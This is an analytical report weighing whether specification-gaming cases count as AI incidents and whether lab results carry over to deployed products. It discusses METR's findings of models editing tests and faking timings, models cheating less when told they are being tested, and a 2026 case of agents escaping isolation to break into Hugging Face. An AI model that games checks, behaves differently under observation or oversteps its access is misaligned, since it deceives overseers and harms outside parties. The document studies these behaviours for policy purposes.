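The arrestor is the most alarming of the three cases to imagine, but one of the easiest to classify as harmless. On a real carrier, the braking force that the simulator miscalculated would have acted on a pilot, and the perfect scores would not have revealed the problem. But someone would first have had to fit the software to real arresting gear and use it without noticing the error. Feldt became suspicious of the results while they were still on his computer. Whether "could plausibly lead to" covers this case is a matter of judgement, and Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide which hazards it wants to address.

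The case of the deleted files is harder to classify. A program removed real files from a real computer without being asked to, whereas the fire in the boat race was only simulated. Still, the files were test answers that the researchers kept for their own experiment, and they presumably lost only one run and the time it took to restore the files.

That is probably enough to count as an AI incident under the OECD's wording. But an official who called it one would persuade hardly anyone, because the same definition also admits a great many small mishaps in software laboratories. Atherton and McGregor try to keep such events out of their database without requiring a catastrophe. They accept a corrected court filing or brief damage to someone's reputation, but they want a documented consequence that matters beyond the malfunction itself.

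The Commission's draft tells providers to consider the scale and monetary value of a harm, and whether anyone can restore the property. This guidance gives a more sensible answer than one sentence of the draft does when read alone. That sentence says damage to property is serious when the property can no longer serve its intended purpose, which is true of a deleted file. The draft adds that the damage should in any case exceed 5 percent of the purchase price, but a home-made text file has no purchase price.

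It also matters who lost the files. None of the four definitions excludes losses to the developer, and Perset and Aranda expressly include harm to organisations. But people who run an experiment choose its risks and can stop it, while customers and bystanders often can't, so a rule meant to protect the public needs evidence about people outside the experiment. GenProg's flood of emails is a slightly better example because it bothered Amazon, which was outside the experiment, though the effect seems to have gone no further than a warning.

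An opponent might also deny that any AI system was involved. Under the EU AI Act, an AI system must infer from its input how to generate outputs. GenProg arguably does this, since it uses test results to decide which program variants to keep, but the small evolved program that deleted the files probably doesn't. The best answer is to treat GenProg as the system and the program as its output. An official can avoid most of these arguments by writing that an evolved program deleted its developers' test files during an experiment.

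### Incident 65

The boat race fails every test in the table, yet the AI Incident Database lists it as *Incident 65*, "Reinforcement Learning Reward Functions in Video Games". The entry's only source is OpenAI's own blog post, and its section on the parties involved reads "Alleged: OpenAI developed and deployed an AI system, which harmed OpenAI."

That sentence looks like a template filled in from three fields, for the developer, the deployer and the harmed party. Entering "OpenAI" in all three produces an allegation that nobody seems to have made. In the attached post, Clark and Amodei call the behaviour harmless in the context of a video game. An official who cites Incident 65 as a harm is therefore relying on a record that its only source contradicts, and an opponent can quickly find this out.

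The record also carries labels of uneven quality from several classification schemes. One scheme, CSETv0, classifies the problem as "Specification", meaning that the system's behaviour did not match its designer's true intentions. That label is correct, but a system can fit it without causing any harm. CSETv0 also has a field for whether an event caused harm or was a near miss. On a summary page of the AI Incident Database, that field is "unclear/unknown" for 44 incidents, "harm caused" for 41 and "near miss" for 15. The public page for Incident 65 shows no value for it.

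MIT's labels, which the record marks as "Machine-Classified", give the timing as "Post-deployment". But by OpenAI's account, the agent was playing a game in an internal benchmark, and no outsider used it or depended on it. The labels also put the case under AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, although the agent was pursuing the score that OpenAI had given it. MIT explains on its incident tracker that a language model classifier produced the data there from the database's raw reports, so such a label should not be cited as a finding that a system was in public use.

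The incident date also needs care. The record lists 22 December 2016, and one classification lists 21 December as an estimate. OpenAI published its post on the 21st, so the incident date is apparently the publication date, give or take a day. Atherton and McGregor allow editors to use the publication date only as a last resort.

The entry is also a poor fit for the database's stated purpose. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) describes a collection of failures "experienced in the real world", meant to show engineers and product managers what can go wrong when someone deploys a system. An engineer who is about to reward a product for scoring points could learn from the boat, so there is a case for including it as a warning, but that doesn't mean the boat harmed anyone.

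Incident 65 is probably in the database because it was added early. McGregor's 2020 paper already cites an Incident 72, so Incident 65 was presumably there when the database opened. The admission rules were deliberately loose. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* describes "adaptive criteria", under which editors accept or reject reports by a growing set of rules, and its *Why "AI Incidents"?* invites people to submit an event when in doubt. Until 2022, editors could only call a report an incident or leave it out, because there was no "issue" category.

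Later decisions were much stricter. In a blog post about the new category, McGregor and colleagues rule that researchers fooling image classifiers by altering street signs is not an incident, because nobody has yet exploited the weakness. Their paper mentions at least nine reports about facial recognition that Israeli security forces had deployed at Palestinian checkpoints. The editors were waiting for a known case of misidentification before admitting these as incidents. A boat in a video game would probably not meet the same standard.

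The 2026 rules presumptively exclude benchmark failures and model errors that stay inside testing and have no consequential use, though editors can override this. The rules apply by default to new and actively revised records, and older ones are left for organised clean-ups. Incident 65's continued presence in the database therefore doesn't show that anyone has re-examined it and found a harm. Atherton and McGregor also say that the database records public allegations and doesn't adjudicate every factual claim. OpenAI's post is the better source for an official who wants to cite the boat race.

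### Are the cases near misses?

There is a good reply to all this. Safety regulators don't wait for bodies, and aviation is the usual example. As McGregor describes the aviation scheme, an *accident* involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an *incident* is an event that substantially increases the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident. If the fire burns crew members before they put it out, it is an accident. McGregor credits much of the industry's growing safety to the systematic study of both, and cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. (That figure comes from a blog, and better engines and training must account for some of it.)

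AI researchers have taken up the idea. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents alongside events that did harm, though it notes that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025. The uses it lists for such reports include finding new risks and checking whether safety measures work. So it would be a mistake to exclude a case merely because nobody got hurt.

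A near miss requires someone who could have been hurt. The cockpit fire happened in a real aircraft with a crew inside, who would probably have been burned without the extinguisher. One way to test a catalogued case is to ask what would have happened if nothing had stopped it. The boat agent would have kept circling the lagoon and collecting points, without hurting anyone.

Even if Feldt had suspected nothing, the arrestor controller would have endangered a pilot only if somebody had also installed it and landed an aircraft with it. The GenProg case comes closest to harm, because only the contents of the disk would have had to be different. If the program had been able to reach somebody's only copy of a thesis, the same deletion would have been a serious loss. But that would have been a different event, and there is no sign that anything so valuable was within reach.

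Atherton and McGregor's robot example also applies here. They don't usually count a failure as near harm when a built-in safeguard contains it as designed, and running an experiment in a simulator is a similar safeguard. A trainee who crashes in a flight simulator has not had a near miss. If regulators counted every contained failure as a near miss, the developers who tested most carefully would look the most dangerous.

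Computer security is a better model for the reply than aviation. Security researchers publish weaknesses in software before anyone has exploited them, and in 2020 the main public register held 141,076 vulnerabilities and exposures. McGregor and colleagues borrow this idea for their "issue" category, arguing that people shouldn't need an example of actual exposure before they take precautions. This seems right, and it removes the need for a victim. However, their example of a vulnerability is a flaw in a web server library, which other people have installed and can fix. The flaw in the boat race was in how one company used one game's score in its benchmark, so nobody else had anything to fix.

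Other developers might also train on a loose proxy. Perset and Aranda allow for this kind of hazard, since they include elements of a system's design and training at any stage of its life. On that reading, the hazard is in some other product, trained on a score that diverges from its purpose in a setting where people could get hurt, and the boat race is evidence of how such training goes wrong. An official who makes this argument has to name that product.

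## Judging whether a game or simulation result carries over to products in use

Once an official has named a product, somebody has to compare it with the experiment. Researchers call this a question of *external validity*, the degree to which a result found in one setting holds in another. "It was only a game" is too quick an answer, because a game and a product can share the feature that caused the failure. "It could happen anywhere" is also too quick. A gaming failure should recur outside the laboratory if four conditions hold together:

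- software optimises the objective automatically
- the system gets enough trials to find a loophole
- the loophole exists in the real setting
- nobody checks the outcome before harm occurs

*Reward Hacking* (2025), an explainer from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, attributes reward hacking to a search for actions that satisfy a defined goal, combined with a flaw in the goal or the training environment. It adds that people still catch many of the results in real use.

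### The boat and the arrestor under each condition

Both cases meet the first condition, because a training algorithm pushed up the boat's score and an evolutionary algorithm selected Feldt's controllers. Some products don't meet it, such as a controller that engineers write by hand and whose results they review once a year. The engineers may still aim at a bad target, but no algorithm is searching thousands of candidate behaviours for the one that scores highest. The official should also find out whether the optimisation stops when the product goes on sale or continues while customers use it.

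The number of trials matters more than intuition suggests. Suppose a system has one chance in 100,000 of stumbling on a loophole in any single trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of finding it at least once in *n* trials is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

which is about 0.1 percent for 100 trials and 99.995 percent for a million. (Real training isn't independent, since a partial success makes similar attempts more likely, but this usually helps the search.) The boat and the arrestor both ran on computers, where trials are cheap. Nobody would let a randomly altered controller catch a real bomber even once.

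This partly conflicts with the third condition, because trials are easiest to run in simulators, where a loophole is also most likely to be artificial. The conflict disappears for products that are themselves software, as in GenProg's experiments, because their real setting can be as easy to run as a simulation.

The arrestor controller exploited an overflow error in the simulator, which recorded very large braking forces as zero. A controller trained on a real carrier with real force sensors would have scored badly for braking too hard. But a developer would train the controller in the simulator and install the highest-scoring version, so the loophole only has to exist in the simulator to affect the product. The "real setting" therefore has to include whatever software the developer uses to score the product.

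The boat's lagoon exists only in CoastRunners, but the flaw in the scoring can occur in other systems. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points for targets as a *shaping reward*, which rewards an agent for intermediate steps so that it learns a task more easily. Such a reward can change which behaviour scores best unless it is *potential-based*, meaning that the designer gives every position a value and the agent earns the difference between its new position's value and its old one's. A boat that moves from a position worth 50 to one worth 60 earns 10 points, and it loses them again on the way back. A full circle therefore earns nothing, if later points count as much as earlier ones. In CoastRunners, the boat earned points each time it hit a target that had reappeared, so every circle raised its score.

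An official can ask a developer whether the system can return to its starting state with more points than it had before. For example, a hypothetical delivery scheduler that earned points for each attempted delivery could gain points by repeatedly sending a van to the same empty house.

Both cases fail the fourth condition, because the researchers noticed the odd behaviour before it could affect anyone else. For a product, the official needs to know who checks the outcome rather than the score, and how quickly. ARI correctly points out that developers have commercial reasons to fix visible failures, but those reasons do little to address invisible ones. For example, a cleaning robot that tips out its bin but finishes with a clean floor would keep its customers. The time available to notice a failure also varies. An inspector might have weeks to notice a wasteful delivery route, but excessive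 braking injures a pilot within seconds, so only a check before installation would help.

### The objection that these are simulator bugs

A manufacturer can object that cases like the arrestor come from programming errors in a simulator, and that fixing the error takes an afternoon and ends the problem. The manufacturer can add that real physics has no overflow errors to exploit, so the case has nothing to do with real products.

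Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that exploits of simulator bugs can seem amusing and irrelevant to the real world. In their example, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, exploiting a fault in the simulated physics. They argued that the bug matters less than the designer's mistaken assumption about how the simulator worked, and that designers make mistaken assumptions about the real world too.

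The designers of a system that optimises traffic, for example, might assume that the computers routing the traffic have no software bugs or security vulnerabilities, and a sufficiently clever agent might find one. The designers need not have made this assumption explicitly. More likely, the possibility of a flaw didn't occur to them, and people overlook more such details as tasks grow more complicated.

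The traffic system was hypothetical, so an official should cite it as an argument rather than a documented case. The argument also depends on an agent clever enough to find the vulnerability, and none of the pre-2020 cases in the master list describes an agent breaking into public infrastructure.

This argument seems right as a reply to "it's just a bug". It is less convincing as a reply to "we patched it", because a designer who discovers a false assumption can often correct it, whether it concerns traffic or simulated physics. The manufacturer would still have to show that it discovers such assumptions before anyone gets hurt, and that its patches work better than Ofria's first two did.

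Failures that would occur in the real world can also go undetected in simulators. Krakovna and colleagues note that designers commonly assume an agent can't affect its own task specification. That holds for an agent confined to a simulation, but in the real world the reward function is stored on a computer and human preferences are in people's heads, and an agent might alter either. The hypothetical traffic system could get a high score by giving useful directions or by nudging drivers towards destinations that are easier to reach. A simulation with drivers whose preferences are fixed would never reveal the second strategy, so a clean record in a simulator is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

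### A controlled experiment from 2022

The early collections record failures that somebody noticed. In a controlled study, researchers choose the systems and objectives in advance and also report the cases where no failure occurred. Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt did this kind of study in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained each agent on a proxy reward and then measured its behaviour against a "true" reward that was not used in training.

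The experiments used four environments. In a traffic simulator, the agent controlled some of the cars on a highway. In an epidemic simulator with a population modelled on Austin, Texas, the agent tightened or relaxed social distancing rules. In a third simulator, it gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. In the Atari game Riverraid, it flew a plane.

The researchers wrote nine faulty proxies for these environments. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, for example by penalising sharp acceleration too lightly. Others used the wrong quantity for the right idea, such as average speed instead of commuting time. One measured the right thing in too small an area, monitoring speed only near where cars joined the highway.

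The researchers varied the agents' capability mainly through the size of their neural networks, which differed by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 depending on the environment. As further checks, they trained some agents for longer, let others choose their actions more precisely, and gave others better information, such as more testing for infection in the epidemic simulation.

| Environment | Faulty proxies | True reward fell | Behaviour shifted abruptly |
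|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Epidemic | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood glucose | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 4 |

The clearest failure came from rewarding average speed on a highway where cars were joining from a ramp. As an invented example, suppose 19 cars are driving along a three-kilometre stretch and one car is waiting to join. If it joins, all 20 slow to 25 metres per second and take 120 seconds. If it stops on the ramp, the other 19 can drive at 30 metres per second and take 100 seconds. The average speed, counting the stopped car as zero, is then 28.5 metres per second, so stopping earns more reward than joining. But if the car is still on the ramp after 15 minutes, the average journey time for all 20 cars will be at least 140 seconds, compared with 120 if it had joined.

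Small networks in the experiment learned to join the highway and slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a *phase transition*. It weakens the common reassurance that a smaller version tested well. A developer who had tested the small network thoroughly would have found a sensible driver and could not have predicted the larger network's behaviour by extending the trend.

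A good correlation between the proxy and the real goal gives little protection against gaming. The researchers found that the proxy and true rewards usually rose and fell together over 30 runs of each agent they checked, yet gaming still occurred. Only the task that substituted average speed for commuting time had a negative correlation. They also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with a trusted agent's. Each of their detectors did poorly on at least one task, ranking a bad agent as more suspicious than a good one less than 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

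Two of the five failures are debatable. In the glucose task, larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. The researchers counted this as a failure because they had defined the true reward as low cost to a patient short of money, but a doctor might call it good treatment. The epidemic agent kept both hospital use and restrictions low, and failed because its proxy left out political cost. The other three failures are hard to dispute, and all come from the traffic simulator. The count also depends on how researchers make an agent more capable. Longer training lowered the true reward in a Riverraid task that underweighted smooth movement, although the researchers' summary lists no failures for that game.

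This study also used only simulations. The glucose simulator extended one that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved, which makes the physiology more credible, but no patients were involved. Some of the Riverraid agents exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of a level, so the manufacturer's objection applies here too. The researchers deliberately made all nine proxies faulty, so the five-out-of-nine result doesn't estimate how often products fail. Unlike the early lists, the study does allow a comparison of weaker and stronger agents under the same bad objective.

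### Cheating by general-purpose models

By 2025, research on specification gaming had moved from small agents built for one task to large language models that write and run software. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gave several models programming and AI research tasks with automatic scoring. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that some models edited the tests, altered the scoring code or looked for the stored answers. When asked to write a fast program, OpenAI's o3 model found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated, and interfered with the timing so that its program appeared almost infinitely fast.

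METR calls this "reward hacking" but notes that the models received no reward during the tests. It infers that they learned to cheat during training, when high scores did earn reward, and continued to cheat on similar tasks.

METR reported the total number of runs, so these results can be stated as rates. It found reward hacking in 39 of 128 runs (about 30 percent) on one set of tasks, RE-Bench, and in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7 percent) on another, HCAST. On one RE-Bench task, o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests that the difference may arise because models could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though those tasks may also have been harder. Either way, the frequency depended heavily on the setting, which is consistent with the third condition. The counts are probably too low, because when METR compared its two detection methods on another model's runs, each method missed at least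 one of the five cases they found between them.

METR saw similar results in the version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public, so this is evidence about a product in use, although not about its effects on users. METR judged the cheating it had seen "relatively benign (if annoying)", since the models cheated openly and their faulty programs usually failed in obvious ways. It was more concerned about how o3 responded to instructions. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on one task, and o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt said the work would help scientists and have real consequences. METR acknowledges that the prompt was contrived and that o3 might behave differently if the stakes were convincing.

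A year later, cheating had become frequent enough to spoil a measurement. METR (2026) tried to estimate the "time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. For a regulator who relies on such tests, this is already a practical consequence, even if no user has suffered a loss. (OpenAI had a right to review the post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.)

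Three later benchmarks give very different rates for the same model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5:

- 11 percent on CheatBench, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. Grok scored 78 percent.
- 4.1 percent in a tracker from the security company Gray Swan, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The range across models ran from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Albeu's *Modelet e OpenAI dhe Anthropic manipulohen më rrallë* dates these results to 1 December and reports that Gray Swan funds its published evaluations itself.
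- about 30 percent on an unfinished benchmark that peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, describes with a warning that the work is very tentative.

These results can all be correct, since the benchmarks use different tasks and different rules for what counts as cheating. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, advises against pooling such results into one rate. It recommends reporting the unit of analysis, the number of independent runs, the model's opportunity to inspect the tests, the rule for deciding what was an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists after someone closes the loophole. The boat race post lacks most of this information. The survey also cites a comparison of two related DeepSeek models, in which the one without extra reinforcement learning exploited loopholes in 0.6 percent of cases and the one with it in 13.9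 percent. This is suggestive evidence for the first condition, but it comes from a single family of models.

peralice reports a further difficulty. In one test environment, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs. When the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 to 53 percent. If the result holds up, a low rate in a test might not predict a low rate in use. Some of Ofria's organisms also behaved differently under test, but nobody had told them in words that they were in one.

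*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) converts the *AI Safety Gridworlds* environments of 2017 into text and tests language models on them. Without any training on the tasks, leading models earned high visible rewards but failed the hidden objective in several environments. Further reinforcement learning didn't correct this in models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, because they settled on a strategy that earned high reward before they had found the safe one. The 2017 environments therefore captured a problem that persists in a very different kind of system. Whether results in these small worlds predict the behaviour of agents that write code or use other software is still unknown, and the paper identifies this question as an important next step.

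*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) is similarly cautious, finding a "consistent weak positive signal" in two studies of reward hacking. In one, researchers trained language models on a series of tasks that were progressively easier to game, and some of the models went on to rewrite their own reward functions, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened less than 1 percent of the time, and later training against gaming did not eliminate it. The review treats the ability as established but leaves open whether models would behave this way in natural conditions, without a training sequence that leads up to it.

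### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking ability on a set of software security problems. The models ran as thousands of agents, which OpenAI meant to keep isolated from each other and from the internet. Some of them got round both restrictions and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 joined the attack.

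OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names reward hacking as a primary driver and describes agents trying to look up solutions online. In METR's somewhat different account, the attack seemed to come mainly from an attempt to understand how the scorer worked, and less from a wish to steal answers. Within hours, the agents had found how to produce the right answers without solving the problems. But they had concluded from a published paper that the scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer, so they looked for a way to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the break-in gained the agents nothing, even in their scores.

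All four conditions held. OpenAI found that attempts at complicated cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model responsible, and that the training reinforced them. The agents had plenty of attempts, and many were working on problems that may have had no solution. Of the 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the problems discussed on the message board. The weaknesses the agents exploited were in real systems. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, about a week after the attack began.

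The breach also resembles the hypothetical traffic system from 2020, with computer networks in place of roads. People had assumed that the infrastructure was secure, and agents pursuing a score found that it was not. The breach makes the manufacturer's objection about simulator bugs much harder to maintain.

The breach was still not a failure of a product that customers were using. The main model was for internal research only, OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the test, and the task itself was to break into software. The investigation was also limited. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, and there were so many records that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR reports that, except where the text says so, OpenAI removed nothing important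 to the conclusions. But Hugging Face was an outsider that had not agreed to take part, so the breach is a different kind of evidence from anything in the pre-2020 lists.

### Reading the new evidence back into 2016 to 2019

In its account of the breach, OpenAI cites the boat race as a sign that reward hacking has long been present in AI systems. The comparison is fair in terms of mechanism.

METR had already pointed out that the boat agent had no general knowledge of what the objects in its game represented, so it could not have known that it was defeating anybody's purpose. By contrast, when METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the fast program followed the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. How much this difference matters depends on the rule. If a regulator wants developers to test their scoring systems for loopholes, both examples support that requirement. If the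 rule concerns models that conceal what they are doing, the boat example is irrelevant, and an official would do better to cite only the recent evidence.

The later findings also fit the 2016 forecast by Amodei and colleagues, who deserve some credit for taking a few odd results from games seriously. But nothing that happened in 2026 contradicts their more modest claim about the simple systems of their time.

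Rates measured in 2025 or 2026 shouldn't be applied to the systems of 2016 to 2019. METR's 30 percent comes from a language model that could read its own scoring code, on tasks that didn't exist in 2016. Even for one current model, the rate ranges from about 4 to about 30 percent depending on the benchmark, so a rate from one benchmark can't safely be assumed to hold for a different kind of machine eight years earlier. Estimating the risk from the earlier systems requires records of which products people were using then, what those products optimised and whom they hurt.

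## Looking for pre-2020 products that failed in the same way

The master list describes no injury and no loss of money or property, but at least one commercial product in use before 2020 harmed people on a large scale by optimising the wrong thing. The journal *Science* published the evidence in October 2019, and the researchers called the problem racial bias.

A product qualifies if it affected people outside the team that built it and optimised a stated objective or proxy. The harm must also have been measured, and traced to the gap between the proxy and its purpose rather than to something like a coding error or an inattentive driver. Most candidates fail this last test, which is also the hardest to check from outside a company because the objective is usually a trade secret.

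### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs more attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to pick out the patients likely to benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used products without naming its manufacturer. *Common healthcare algorithm biased reduces care for black patients*, in Becker's Hospital Review, cites the Wall Street Journal in identifying the seller as Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group.

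The algorithm uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medication and costs but not race, to predict the patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital in the study automatically identified for its programme patients who scored above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who decided whether to enrol them.

The study covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The researchers had each patient's algorithm score, insurance claims and medical records, so they could compare the score with how ill the patient turned out to be.

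Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Yet their costs were almost the same: among the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. The algorithm was built to predict costs and did so well, so anyone who checked it only against costs would have found little sign of bias.

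The problem arose because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the reasons, an algorithm that predicts cost accurately will tend to rank a Black patient below an equally sick White one.

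The researchers estimated in two ways how many Black patients the algorithm was leaving out.

| How the top 3 percent of patients were chosen | Black patients in that group |
|---|---|
| Original algorithm | 17.7% |
| Original algorithm, after a simulated correction | 46.5% |
| New model trained to predict total cost | 14.1% |
| New model trained to predict avoidable cost | 21.0% |
| New model trained to predict active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

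The simulated correction starts from the original ranking. If a White patient just above the cut-off is healthier than a Black patient just below it, the two swap places, and the swapping continues until the patients on either side of the cut-off are equally ill. This procedure produces the widely quoted rise from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The rise is a good measure of the disparity but a poor guide to what a better product would achieve, because the simulation uses the number of conditions patients turned out to have, which a real product would have to predict.

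The three new models are more realistic. The researchers trained them on two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest, changing only what each one predicted. Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients, from 14.1 to 26.7 percent. An official could cite these two figures to show what a better proxy could do.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and confirmed the result. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758. This is unusually good evidence that the change worked, though the trial used existing records and the improved version had not yet reached hospitals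 when the paper came out.

### How much harm the study measured

The study measured who missed out on help. It didn't track how many of those patients became sicker as a result, so an official can't cite it as evidence of deaths or hospital admissions.

By a rough estimate, the better proxy would have given Black patients at this one hospital about 130 more patient-years of extra care (a patient-year is one patient observed for one year). The sample covers about 100,000 patient-years, and the programme enrolled 1.3 percent of them, or about 1,300. Black patients accounted for 19.2 percent of those, or about 250. In the researchers' simulation, giving the same number of places to the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions raises the Black share to 29.2 percent, or about 380.

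That is a modest number for one hospital, but the algorithm affected millions of people. Industry estimates suggest that tools of this kind score roughly 200 million Americans each year. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite a Society of Actuaries comparison of the ten most widely used algorithms, which judged them all by how well they predicted cost. Regulators therefore have a known population of products built around the same proxy, which the gaming catalogues can't provide. Nobody had measured the resulting disparity in every one of these products, but a regulator would know which ones to examine.

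Doctors reviewed the referrals but did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, barely more than the 18.3 percent expected if the hospital had enrolled patients at random within each band of scores. Human review is not much of a safeguard if the reviewer starts from the same bad score.

The health algorithm passes all four tests. People depended on it, it had a clear proxy, and the researchers measured a loss and traced it to that proxy. They could do this because they had access to its inputs, outputs and objective, which outsiders almost never get.

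### Why it is different from a loophole

The health algorithm arguably meets Krakovna and colleagues' definition of specification gaming, because it predicted cost as instructed but didn't find the patients who most needed help.

But the algorithm didn't exploit a loophole. Unlike the boat agent, it had no actions to try. Its developers fitted it to past records, and it couldn't raise its score by changing what a patient's treatment cost. An honest clerk told to rank people by expected cost from the same records would have produced much the same disparity.

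The master list includes prediction systems as well as agents that act, so that distinction doesn't fully explain the difference. For example, the image classifier timed a hard drive, and the networks learned the alternating order of food and poison. These systems got the right answers in ways their designers had not intended. The health algorithm predicted cost in the way its designers intended, but they had overlooked that accurate cost predictions were often wrong about health.

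The case is strong evidence that a reasonable-looking proxy can hurt people at scale, but because of this difference, it doesn't support the claim that more capable systems find more loopholes. A better predictor of cost would still have passed over sick patients who cost little. The difference also means that a developer could search for exploits for years without finding this problem. Comparing the scores with a direct measure of illness, separately for each group of patients, was enough to reveal it.

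A defender of the product could argue that the proxy didn't fail if buyers wanted the algorithm to find expensive patients. The programme exists partly to save money, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that this made predicting cost a reasonable choice. The patients their total-cost model ranked highest accounted for 16.5 percent of all costs, compared with 12.1 percent for those the chronic-conditions model ranked highest.

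This defence doesn't quite work, because even a manager who cared only about savings should have changed the proxy. These programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, so the relevant costs are the avoidable ones, such as emergency visits and hospital stays. The model trained on avoidable costs identified 21.5 percent of these costs, compared with 18.7 percent for the total-cost model, and it also selected more Black patients.

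### Recommendation systems on YouTube and Facebook

Recommendation systems seem a closer match for the boat race. Their recommendations change what people do next, and the systems then learn from that behaviour. A video service might shift viewers' tastes towards whatever keeps them watching, much as Krakovna and colleagues imagined a traffic system nudging drivers.

The proxies were public, and both YouTube and Facebook announced changes that replaced one proxy with another. In 2012 YouTube said it would favour videos that people kept watching over ones they only clicked on, because clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In January 2018 Facebook said its feed would prioritise posts likely to start conversations between people.

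Evidence of bad recommendations also existed by 2019. The first entry in the AI Incident Database, as McGregor describes it, concerns YouTube Kids recommending inappropriate content to children. In January 2019, YouTube said it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, such as those promoting false medical cures, which amounts to admitting that its system had been recommending material the company considered harmful. Neither example establishes that pursuing watch time was to blame. An inappropriate video can reach a child because a filter missed it, whatever the ranking system is designed to maximise.

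Researchers disagreed most about whether YouTube drew people towards political extremism. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro et al., 2019) tracked people's comments over several years and found that many who commented on far-right channels had earlier commented on milder ones. *Algorithmic Extremism* (Ledwich and Zaitsev, posted in December 2019) concluded that YouTube's recommendations steered viewers towards mainstream channels. Neither team could see the recommendations that YouTube showed real users based on their viewing history, which are the ones that matter for this question.

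Even a perfect record of what people watched wouldn't have shown whether recommendations made their views more extreme, because people already drifting towards extreme views may look for extreme videos themselves. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would want to randomly assign similar people to versions of the same service with different ranking objectives and compare them months later. Only the company could run that experiment. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, first circulated in 2019, Allcott and colleagues came as near as outsiders could by paying people to leave Facebook for four weeks. Well-being improved slightly, but participants gave up the whole service, including their friends' messages and photographs, so the result can't be attributed to how Facebook ranks posts.

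The harm is also hard to count. Hoffmann (2025) studied more than 200 entries in the AI Incident Database for *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* and points out that many harms never appear in such a database because they don't happen as separate events. For example, if a teenager sleeps badly after two years of watching late-night videos, there is no single date on which the harm occurred.

Whether the YouTube case counts as specification gaming also depends on the company's purpose. If YouTube aimed to hold people's attention and sell advertising, watch time was close to the real goal and the system was not gaming anything. Hoffmann puts search and recommendation systems that work as intended but have bad side effects under "integration harm", separately from AI failures. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) make the related point that an objective which benefits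 a system's owner may be inherently harmful to somebody else. The company's purpose may not matter much to a viewer, but an official who wants to cite the case as specification gaming would have to show that the company intended something else.

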